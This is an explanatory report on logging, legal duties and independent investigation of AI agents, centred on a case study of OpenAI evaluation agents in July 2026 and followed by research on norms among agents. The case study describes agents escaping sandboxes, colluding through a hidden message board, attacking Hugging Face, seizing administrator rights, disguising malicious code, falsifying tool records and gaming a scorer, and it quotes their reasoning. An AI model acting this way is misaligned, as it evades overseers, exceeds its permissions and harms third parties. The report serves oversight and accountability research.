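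Records are vulnerable before they are locked away, because a live monitor has to read the text first, and after they are released, because nobody can take them back. Stored records are also at risk, since two holders could collude or a court could order them to unlock everything.

Storing the content separately from the action log, as described earlier, means that a stolen password for one store doesn't open the other, though an administrator with access to both can still link their records. In a post of 6 October 2026, METR argued that companies should treat observability tools as security-critical infrastructure because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. This is a reason to restrict who can change the records, separately from who can read them.

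Deleting records early is a simple and effective way to protect privacy. Chan and colleagues cite a "no-logging" service from Google that kept logs for only 72 hours. But a 72-hour rule would have destroyed the evidence of Anthropic's false police tip more than two months before the company discovered it.

The last option is to have software read the records without any person seeing them. Chan and colleagues compare this to a messaging app that deletes harmful messages automatically and keeps no chat log. The software can enforce clear rules, such as a spending cap, but if it misses something, there is no record to investigate. False alarms also send some innocent people's text to human reviewers. In the earlier example with 100,000 sessions a day, three automated layers passed about six harmless sessions a day to a person, or around 2,200 a year. This is a tiny share of the total and far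 better than having staff browse the logs.

Automated reading does much less to limit the power of whoever writes the monitor's instructions, because they can change what it searches for. A monitor that looks for fraud could be switched to look for employees discussing a union, without the firm collecting any more records. The firm should therefore log changes to the instructions and let someone outside the security team check them.

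### What the law requires

The EU AI Act's detailed rules on logs apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. They would cover the hiring agent described earlier but probably not a purchasing agent.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 19, the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 gives deployers a similar duty. It also requires them to assign oversight to competent people and to tell workers before using such a system in the workplace. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that those people can understand its limits, override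 its output and stop it.

These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and to 2 August 2028 for those that are part of regulated products.

The Act therefore covers action logs but doesn't mention reasoning text. A lawyer might argue that some reasoning counts as a recorded event. But companies have to keep only the logs they control, and a deployer that receives only summaries doesn't control the raw reasoning. The tiered storage scheme described earlier keeps short records for six months and most full content for 14 days. That might well be enough to comply, provided the short records include events such as a compaction that dropped an instruction.

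EU data protection law, by contrast, bars companies from keeping personal data longer than necessary and lets the saleswoman ask the firm what it holds about her. A firm with six months of logs should be able to explain why they still contain the sentence about the hospital.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most advanced models. It requires the large ones to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of these models and send summaries to the state, normally every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents, including cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

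SB 53 doesn't require anyone to keep action logs or reasoning text, but a developer without either would struggle to tell whether a model had deceived it or whether the developer had anything to report. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, who found no publicly named person or team responsible for the risk assessments or the quarterly summaries. Each company may well have someone responsible for this work, but outsiders can't check.

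Illinois's SB 315 concerns independent audits. An audit can cover action logs or reasoning text only if the auditor has access to them. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) sort the possible evidence into four types. Structural information includes safety policies and organisation charts, and procedural information includes internal reports and the design of controls. Operational information includes incident records and staff interviews. Only technical information includes the logs and monitoring systems.

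An auditor who sees only the first two types can confirm that a company has a logging policy. To find out whether the logs captured a payment, the auditor needs technical access. Gomez and colleagues warn that this access also increases security risk. They discuss secure "clean rooms" and limits on how long and how fast auditors can view material. Their paper is about internal audit, but outside auditors face the same trade-off. Gomez and colleagues also judge that findings about logging and access controls stay valid longer than findings about a model's behaviour, because models change faster.

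The Oxford and SaferAI researchers propose that companies publish redacted or aggregated indicators and give the complete operational data to a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute. This is a reasonable compromise because it lets the public see trends without exposing personal data such as a saleswoman's email, although it gives one institution a great deal of sensitive material.

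Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is voluntary guidance, so companies have no legal duty to follow it. It covers human accountability, limits on agents' permissions, and monitoring after deployment. It recommends logging an agent's actions and suggests logging its plan and reasoning for the user to check.

Neither the EU Act nor SB 53 requires developers to keep a model's reasoning readable. The closest thing is the Frontier Model Forum's voluntary norm that developers should publish monitorability scores.

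### Can anyone be accountable for an unreadable agent?

*Suspicious Minds* (Winter and O'Keefe, 2026), a Lawfare article, argues that AI that can't be monitored undermines accountability, and that developers shouldn't give up scrutiny to gain capability. It opens with the incidents of 2026 and calls the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face a "conspiracy", a legal term for an agreement to commit a crime. Using that term requires evidence of what the agents were trying to do, as well as what they did.

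According to Just Security, criminal liability generally requires both a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind, such as intent. An action log alone often can't show whether a breach was deliberate or a mistake, so an investigator who can't read the agent's reasoning has very little evidence about state of mind. Before today's agents existed, Bathaee (2018) raised the problem that opaque AI poses for legal tests of intent in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*.

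An agent's reasoning also matters for preventing illegal acts. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues for designing agents to obey human laws, because agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a person did them. A developer who sees an agent obey the law in a test can't tell from its actions alone whether it would also do so when nobody was checking, but its reasoning can help show this.

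However, a court may not need the agent's reasons. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* points out that an AI can't legally have a guilty mind, and is neither an employee nor a senior manager. US law makes a corporation responsible for what its employees do within their jobs and for its benefit. In English law, liability depends on whether a senior manager acted within the scope of their authority. Both tests depend on a human's state of mind, and prosecutors can look for evidence of it in emails, test results and ignored warnings, which exist whether or not the model's reasoning is readable. For compensation, lawmakers could adopt strict liability, which makes a company pay for the damage without proof of fault.

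This reply is convincing about compensation. If the firm loses £40,000 to a fraudster, it could use strict liability and a good action log to recover the money without anyone knowing why the agent paid. The reply is less convincing where the law depends on fault. To prove that a company could have prevented the harm, a prosecutor has to show that the company could have foreseen it, and the agent's earlier reasoning may be the only place where the warning signs appeared. If the model's reasoning is unreadable, the company could claim that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

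Courts could treat the choice of an unreadable design as evidence of carelessness. That would keep people accountable and give companies a reason to preserve readable reasoning. So Winter's conclusion seems too strong if it means that no one could be held responsible for an unreadable agent. But Winter seems right that assigning fault and preventing a repeat would become harder.

### Letting outsiders investigate

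On 28 July 2026, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate serious misbehaviour by agents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely.

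METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 examined the risks from agents used inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed their most capable internal models and non-public information. The report documented 44 incidents in which, as The Decoder puts it, agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents escaped their sandboxes or gave themselves extra permissions, while others fabricated results or tried to hide what they had done.

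The 44 incidents are only a count, so a reader can't work out how common such behaviour is without knowing how many tasks the agents ran. A company with good monitoring will also find more incidents than one with poor monitoring, so a high number could partly reflect honesty. The count does show that the problem wasn't confined to one unusual case.

METR thinks a thorough investigation should first establish which models and safeguards were involved, how the agent's reasoning developed, and whether it deceived people or colluded with other instances. Investigators should then look for the cause by checking whether particular training runs had rewarded similar behaviour, and assess whether the company's planned fix would work.

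Investigators need much more than a copy of the log. METR wants them to be able to run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, and interview staff. It also wants them to be able to run automated classifiers over the training data, for example to count how often similar incidents occurred during training. A deeper study would remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changed. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

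Some companies have voluntarily granted part of this access. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems, and in October METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI with an employee of Redwood Research. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities, so voluntary access can produce findings that may be unwelcome to the company.

But the company still sets the terms of access. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people worked at OpenAI over a total of six days, and OpenAI could redact what they published. They stated that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. A commenter on the LessWrong copy praised the investigators but called the terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the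 US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, required by law if companies won't offer it.

Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, call for a federal investigator that can compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR. They say that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to examine the technical facts of the Hugging Face breach, and that, as far as they know, everyone who has examined it did so with OpenAI's consent.

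Such a body could obtain only records that still exist. If a company deletes full transcripts after 14 days and an investigation opens on day 20, a legal power to compel them would be useless. The law would also have to require companies to stop deleting records as soon as they discover a serious incident, at least for the agents involved.

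## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026: what the records showed

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to work separately, but they had found a way to communicate. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation based largely on the agents' raw reasoning. The two reports make the incident an unusually good test of observability. OpenAI had recorded most of what mattered, some of it weeks before the attack, but hardly anyone had read it.

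The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent ran in its own sandbox without direct internet access. But the sandboxes shared a package server for downloading software, and the agents learned to leave notes for one another on it.

### Ten weeks of warnings

This timeline follows OpenAI's report, with a few details from METR.

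| Date | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Wrote a first stray file to the package server | No known response |
| 12–13 May | Left a note asking for a missing file; others found it and added requests | No known response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet, partly with information from the notes | Around this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
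| 26–27 June | Took over administrator rights on the server | An alarm went off about network scanning; responders found the board but let the run continue |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the server | Staff found the takeover and rebuilt the server without the old notes |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and built a new board | No known response |
| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
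| 16–17 July | – | Hugging Face announced the break-in; OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Broke further into OpenAI's systems | An alarm led OpenAI to stop the evaluation and trace the attack to its own agents |

OpenAI discovered what its agents had done 69 days after they left the first note. By 5 July, people at the company had seen part of the problem three times. On 27 June, responders traced the network scanning to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server as a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't appreciate that the message board existed or why it mattered. They had the known hole closed, and the cyber evaluations restarted on 7 July. The next day, the agents found a new way out and a new way to leave notes.

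Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

OpenAI discovered its own role almost by accident. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. Three days later it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that its investigators had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them while dealing with its own intruder. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail. The stolen credentials linked the two companies' records, as a shared task number would have, because they were among the few things that appeared in both.

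### What nobody was watching

OpenAI kept the agents' transcripts, including their reasoning, but was not monitoring them for signs of misalignment. The company had concentrated its chain-of-thought monitoring on internal programming work and left research workloads such as this evaluation largely unmonitored. It had also switched off the safeguards that its customers' agents run with, to measure the models' full abilities. Only general security tools remained, and they raised alarms about network scans, an outage and odd account activity, but the alarms did not show what the agents were trying to do.

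Of the four oversight surfaces, the chain of thought would probably have given the earliest clear sign. The stray file of 20 April came first, but it wasn't suspicious by itself. On 8 May an agent that couldn't open some linked documents reasoned at length about how to get them, then tried and failed to break through the package server. Four days later another agent reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file it needed, and left the first note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From then on, the communication surface was almost as informative as the chain of thought, since anyone who opened the note could understand it.

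Finding these few episodes among millions of training attempts would still have been hard in May, but it should have been much easier by July, as OpenAI's later replay suggests.

The agents' reasoning also changed the explanation of the attack. When METR searched a sample of transcripts, it found that agents often acknowledged the attack was out of scope, and it found none that concluded the attack was part of the task. One agent noted that attacking outside infrastructure went beyond its assignment and continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At the end of July, Fortune (2026) had reported that the models may not even have considered what they were doing cheating, which was a fair reading of their actions alone.

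The two August reports also differ on the motive. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR concludes that they mainly wanted to know how the tasks were scored. To pass a task, an agent had to retrieve a "flag", a piece of secret data, by using a specified flaw. *Brief independent investigation* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had a universal cheat that let them work out the flags without using the flaw. But they had read the benchmark's research paper and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag improperly.

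OpenAI hadn't built that check, and as far as the investigators know, the agents could have submitted the flags and passed. The agents broke into another company largely to learn about the check, a motive the investigators could not have learned from an action log alone.

The evidence for this motive is good but not conclusive. METR had a model classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model tagged 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other attempts. An agent could have both motives, and the investigators didn't have time to check the tags carefully.

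### Tasks that no model had solved

No model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, according to OpenAI. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

The 93% is a share of tasks, not messages. An unsolved task isn't necessarily impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks can't be solved with the specified flaw, which would be more than 198 tasks. Perhaps models had found correct flags for some of these tasks by other means.

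Impossible tasks don't fully explain the behaviour, since an agent can also give up. OpenAI had trained the internal research model behind most of the attack to be highly persistent, and it rarely gave up. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board. OpenAI's review of one training run also found that agents increasingly probed systems they weren't meant to touch, and sometimes earned rewards for it. During that run, unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as common overall, but serious ones, such as those that shared data, increased sharply. A monitor that counted only how often agents communicated would have missed that increase.

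The practical lesson for an ordinary deployer is to treat a blocked task as a risk. If a purchasing agent can't open the contract it was told to check, it should have an easy way to report that and stop.

### How three people read 1,300 transcripts

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Their final material included about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and a copy of the main board. They couldn't read all this themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol search the transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. METR estimates that the work used about $400,000 of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript.

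The investigators also checked whether their transcripts covered the relevant activity. During the second visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could initially identify the agent behind only three of those. OpenAI's larger check suggested that the set contained about 30% of the relevant activity.

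OpenAI then supplied a much broader set of records. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and the probable author of six more. Given the sample size, the true share of messages they could trace exactly could plausibly be between 86% and 97%. They estimate that the final set covers slightly over 90% of the activity on the board. Any outside auditor could use this test, because it doesn't rely on the company's word that the records are complete.

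The transcripts did not record the time of each action, which any action log should include. The investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When they tested this method by hiding known times and predicting them, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest error was about nine hours. The order of events is therefore reliable in most places but not everywhere.

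Their reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol is a more serious weakness. The model once overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and once invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to take the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. One agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a routine test, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy of the model suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

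GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them but aren't confident they would have noticed. Using a different company's model for at least some of the reading would have been a useful check.

The agreed scope excluded some important questions, including how training had produced the behaviour and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. OpenAI had also restricted access to the internal model that drove the attack, so the investigators couldn't run it to test what would have made its agents stop.

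### Records that the agents had altered

The imagined scorer gave agents a reason to falsify their records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contain tool calls where the recorded command or result isn't the real one. The cases METR found were all small, obvious experiments, but the investigators can't rule out more skilful falsification, which would be harder to spot.

This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders or monitors see. OpenAI may have meant different runs or different logs. If so, it should say which ones, because outsiders need to know whether the logs its monitors see are reliable.

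A hash chain wouldn't have caught these entries, but an independent record from the machine that ran the command might have, if the agent couldn't alter that record too.

The agents' reasoning was a useful check on their actions. A search for agents planning to manipulate their own chains of thought found none. Many agents wrote openly about falsifying the rest of the transcript, apparently because they assumed the scorer wouldn't read their reasoning.

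The copy of the message board may not match what the agents originally posted. OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights and could probably have edited or deleted messages. The investigators think significant changes are unlikely, because they saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed. But they had no transcripts from 19 July, when tampering would have been easiest. If OpenAI had regularly sent fingerprints of the board's contents to a separate machine, the investigators could have checked the copy against them.

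### An organisation of their own

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for these evaluations. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them used the main board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Agents began by asking for help with their own tasks. Within a day or so, they had divided into teams working on ways to fool the scorer.

The agent that started the board soon handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer became a coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board during the time it was active. Some recipients passed parts of the work on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator.

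Agents also developed rules for sharing equipment. An agent could "own" a file or a job, and others could call "HOLD", "STOP" or "VETO". In one case, a file disappeared while its owner wasn't responding. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write there. It checked how others had handled a similar case, then announced a countdown. When nobody objected, it put the file back, and the owner thanked it after returning.

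The rules didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and took their silence as consent. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys, and together they sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent then acted on a signature without checking it.

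Some agents gave up their own chances of success to help the group. Some experiments might crash an agent or make its task impossible to complete, and coordinators recruited agents that had little budget left for these. One volunteer got permission to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". Another tried to delay, came under pressure to keep its promise, and apparently decided to go ahead. Its earlier reasoning included the line "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective."

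Objections from other agents occasionally prevented harm. One agent asked the board for consent to email a researcher from a compromised account and request access to a dataset. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to gain access, and the first agent complied. But the attack continued. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did, though some reported their concerns to the board instead.

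METR's account relies on a model's summaries, which may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. The agents didn't find a general way to fool the imagined scorer during the period studied, and some of their teamwork may have been wasted. Even so, they achieved things that METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have.

### Guarding agents one at a time

OpenAI was running these agents without many of its per-agent safeguards, so the incident doesn't show that such safeguards are useless. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and harness that its customers use cut agents' tendency to compromise outside systems more than 100-fold. Auto-Review would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI tested.

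But even a low failure rate per agent can be too high for a large group. Suppose each of 10,000 agents has a 1 in 5,000 chance of escaping and telling the others how. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^10,000 ≈ 86%.

Making each agent 100 times safer lowers this to about 2%, but with a million such agents it would be back to 86%. The calculation also assumes that agents fail independently, and here they influenced one another. Before one agent's method of getting into Hugging Face was confirmed, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack. Afterwards the share quickly rose above 90%.

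Stopping individual agents also has limits, because later agents can use what they learned. On 19 July, agents from a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the package server and used them to regain administrator rights. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

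Monitoring also has to cover the places where agents can exchange messages. The agents built their first message board with access OpenAI had given them for downloading software, so a monitor that checked one action at a time could have passed each note as a permitted write. Within three hours of the first message on the main July board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. A simple count of the sandboxes writing to the same folder could have raised an alarm that evening, more than two days before the attack.

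## Norms among agents: how they work and when they hold

In July, the agents on OpenAI's package server followed rules of file ownership that nobody had programmed. If agents can develop rules and hold one another to them, people might use the same process to keep agents honest in places that no single company controls.

### Norms, habits, conventions and enforced rules

A norm depends on what group members expect of one another and how they react to breaches. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, follow the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri in separating empirical expectations, which are beliefs about what others typically do, from normative expectations, which are beliefs about what one ought to do. A norm exists when members of a group act in a certain way and hold both kinds of expectation about it.

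Suppose several suppliers' agents sell parts on the same marketplace. Their logs might show four regular patterns.

| Pattern | Example | What keeps it going |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | One agent always sends invoices at 09:00 | Its own settings, whatever the others do |
| Convention | All the agents write dates as year-month-day | Matching the others is useful, so nobody gains by deviating |
| Norm | Agents promise only delivery dates they can meet | A false date could win an order, but the others expect honesty and avoid agents that lie |
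| Enforced rule | The marketplace rejects orders above £10,000 | The software blocks them, whatever the agents expect |

The boundaries aren't sharp, since a convention becomes a norm once people start to disapprove of those who ignore it. But the difference matters when circumstances change. If the marketplace stops publishing late deliveries, agents that were honest out of habit will stay honest, but those that were honest to avoid losing customers may not. Someone who had seen only the honest delivery dates couldn't have predicted whether the agents would stay honest.

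### What keeps a norm going among people

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems for generations without a regulator. One case in her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) is Alanya, on the Turkish coast, where fishers drew lots for fishing spots and moved by one spot each day. A fisher whose spot was taken would notice at once and had good reason to object. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements usually had clear rules, monitors who were users or answered to users, and penalties that started small and grew with repeated breaches.

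Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast explained in *What Is Law?* (2012) how punishment can work without a central authority to carry it out. One customer who boycotts a dishonest seller does little damage, so the boycott deters only if others join. Each customer has to expect the others to take part, which is difficult if they disagree about what counts as dishonest. A shared, public way of classifying acts as wrong or acceptable solves this problem.

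A norm therefore needs a known rule, a good chance that someone will notice a breach, a sanction, and the expectation that others will apply the sanction. On the marketplace, a buyer has to notice the late delivery and tell the other buyers, who have to stop ordering from the seller. The seller has to expect this before it promises a date.

The rule also has to cover the right act. In an experiment in *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), researchers told agents to send requests for changes to other agents' resources only through an administrator. The agents stopped asking the owners directly, but the owners saw the requests in a shared channel and made the changes anyway. Limiting what helpers may do worked better than limiting requests.

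### When a breach pays

Suppose a breach gains an agent *g*. Others notice it with probability *q*, and if they do, they impose a cost *s*. The expected cost is *q* × *s*, so an agent that cares only about its own payoff complies when

*q* × *s* ≥ *g*.

With a gain of 2 and a sanction of 10, *q* has to reach 0.2 if the agent keeps the gain even when caught. If the group takes the gain back, the condition becomes *q* × *s* ≥ (1 − *q*) × *g*, and *q* only has to reach about 0.17.

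For a norm to hold, peers have to report breaches as well as notice them. Suppose ten peers each have an independent 5% chance of spotting a breach. The chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, which is well above the threshold. If only a quarter of those who spot it report it, the chance of a report falls to about 12%, and committing the breach becomes worthwhile. Reporting takes effort and benefits everybody, so each peer would rather leave it to another.

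The sanction is often exclusion. Say membership of the group is worth *b* per round, and let the discount factor β be the value today of one unit of benefit in the next round. An excluded agent loses *b* in every later round, so

*s* = β*b* + β²*b* + β³*b* + … = β*b* / (1 − β).

With *b* = 1 and β = 0.9, exclusion costs 9, and *q* has to reach 2/9, or about 0.22.

That total includes rounds far in the future, which many agents don't have. An agent with two rounds of work left loses only 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 if it is excluded, so it gains from a breach worth 2 even if the others are certain to catch it. In its last round, it loses nothing by being excluded. A purchasing agent that exists for one three-day task is always near its last round, although the firm that runs it may trade with the same suppliers for years.

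People often follow norms when nobody is looking, for instance because they would feel guilty otherwise. If breaking the norm carries an internal penalty *m*, the condition becomes *q* × *s* + *m* ≥ *g*. In the first example, *q* needs to be only 0.1 if *m* = 1, and the norm holds even if nobody ever watches once *m* = 2.

### Punishing something that can restart

An operator can replace an expelled agent with an identical copy under a new identifier. If the copy gets in after two rounds, the loss from exclusion is again 1.71, plus the cost of the new identifier. The group could require a deposit that cheaters forfeit, or offer newcomers less until they have a track record. Both measures also make entry harder for honest newcomers.

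Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Norms at a Price*. They cite the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued that reliable cooperation can be rational, but only if others can tell better than chance whether a person is disposed to cooperate, and can exclude cheats from future cooperation. They say a trained model has no lasting interests that exclusion could harm, because it loses nothing by being replaced.

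This may be right about the model, but sanctions can still work on the organisation using it. If the marketplace expels the purchasing agent, the firm loses suppliers and has a reason to fix the agent. The threat of expulsion could also influence an agent during its current task, because an expelled agent can't finish the purchase.

Some evidence suggests that agents avoid their own exclusion, but also that this aversion is unstable. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), agents voted on laws that removed members from their group. One model, Qwen 3.5 122B, voted for 85% of its own proposals to remove a peer and 3% of its own proposals to remove itself. Seven of the eight models leaned the same way. In a separate test, however, changing one sentence in the prompt raised approval of self-removal from 2.5% to 91%, so the size of *s* for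 such an agent depends partly on who writes its instructions.

Excluding an agent can still protect a group even if the threat of exclusion doesn't deter that agent. The group has to recognise the agent when it returns, which depends on the identifiers described earlier.

### Conventions without a leader

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether language-model agents can settle on a shared convention by themselves. They repeatedly paired two agents at random from a population of 24, and each agent picked one of ten letters. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points. Otherwise, both lost 50. Each agent remembered only its last five interactions and wasn't told that a wider population existed.

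With three of the four models, all the agents in a population were using the same letter by about the 15th round. Agents built on the fourth model, the oldest, took longer. Agents also reached consensus in populations of 200, and when they had 26 letters to choose from.

The agents came to favor some letters over others, even when no individual agent had an initial preference. In a version with only the letters Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1 70B picked M 50.8% of the time in their first interaction, statistically indistinguishable from chance. By the third interaction they picked it 56.3% of the time, because they responded differently to the same history when the letters were swapped. Later rounds amplified the difference. A developer who tested one agent alone would have seen no sign of which letter the group would adopt.

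The researchers then added agents that always used the other letter, to see how many it took to convert everyone. The share needed ranged from 2% of the population to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. The 2% was a single agent in a population of 48. In comparable experiments with people, the tipping point was about 25%.

This is good evidence that agents can coordinate without a leader, but little evidence about whether they can follow a norm when they would gain by breaking it. Every agent did best by matching its partner, so *g* was never positive and no agent had to punish another.

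### Sharing a lake

A shared resource is a harder test because each agent gains by taking more than its share. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim in which five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. After each month's catch, the remaining fish double, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tons, the lake recovers fully. If one takes 20, that agent gains 10 tons and the lake starts the next month with only 80. The agents choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and talk about it. (Two other versions, about pasture and pollution, use the same arithmetic.)

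The best of the 15 models, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53.3% of runs (8 of 15). Many smaller models exhausted it in the first month. Agents that could talk to each other overused the resource 21% less than those that couldn't. When a selfish newcomer joined a group that had had three months to settle into cooperation, the survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, though in some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

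These results come from models that have long been superseded. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) added newer models and found that DeepSeek-V3, like GPT-4o, sustained the fishery for the full 12 months. Groups that failed had typically taken more than 70% of the fish in their first harvest.

In Rehm's 2026 version, agents can also make laws. They write each law as a short computer program, test it on a copy of the simulation and vote on it. Approved laws take effect automatically. Each agent needs seven units of fish a round to survive, so a group of five needs 35. Rehm ran eight models five times each, with and without lawmaking.

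When the lake could sustainably supply 50 units a round, nobody starved in 52.5% of runs without lawmaking and 75.0% of runs with it. This difference is suggestive at best, because the p-value rose from 0.035 to 0.211 after correction for the six comparisons Rehm made. When the supply fell to 28 units, too little for five agents, the shares were 0% and 2.5%.

In the harsh version, the group had to remove a member unless it had saved enough. The agents knew how to write a law that did this, but they seldom passed one. Across all versions, laws whose preview named the member to be removed made up 16.9% of proposals, and 1.6% of them passed. When Rehm replayed one exile law with different previews, it won approval 8% of the time if the preview named the member and 55% of the time if the removal came later. These laws were mostly meant to reduce demand, not to punish overfishing, but the same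 reluctance would weaken exclusion as a sanction, because a group whose members won't vote to expel anyone has a low *q* however closely they watch one another.

### Punishment by peers

Economists study sanctions with the public goods game. Each player gets some tokens and can put any number into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among the players. The group does best if everyone contributes everything, but each player does better by keeping its own tokens. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) recounts two classic results with people. Fehr and Gächter found in 2000 that letting players punish one another sustains cooperation, and Gürerk and colleagues found in 2006 that people choose to move to groups that have sanctions.

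Language-model agents may not respond to punishment as people do. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), adding punishment slightly lowered the agents' contributions at every model size tested. Agents that contributed more also received more punishment, so the sanction reduced the payoff from complying. Agents that had just been punished did not retaliate in the next round, though people might.

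Models that reason better don't necessarily cooperate more. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues in which agents could pay to sanction one another. Traditional models contributed 69–94%, while OpenAI's o1 and o3 reasoning models contributed 27–63% and explicitly reasoned their way to free-riding. Current models may behave differently.

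Muralidharan and colleagues studied both what agents did and what they expected of one another. Twelve agents played 20 rounds in groups of four, starting each round with 10 tokens. The tokens they contributed went into a pot, which was multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among the group. An agent therefore got back 0.4 of each token it contributed, and was 0.6 better off keeping it. After each round, the researchers privately asked every agent what group members typically gave and what they ought to give.

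Asking these questions raised average contributions by 0.58 to 1.39 tokens in all four models. The agents saw their earlier answers when making their next decision, so the questions probably worked as reminders. Agents' answers also grew more alike over time, but they agreed more about what others did than about what others should do.

Discussion had nearly six times the effect of peer ratings. Agents that gave too little got worse ratings and were less likely to be chosen to start a new group, but this barely changed what they gave next. When the researchers replaced four of the 12 agents with ones that expected half as much, the gap between old and new members almost closed within five rounds if the group had already played for 20. If it had played only ten rounds before the replacement, some of the gap remained. The four models were small and old, and an agent's report of what it expects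 may not reflect anything inside the model.

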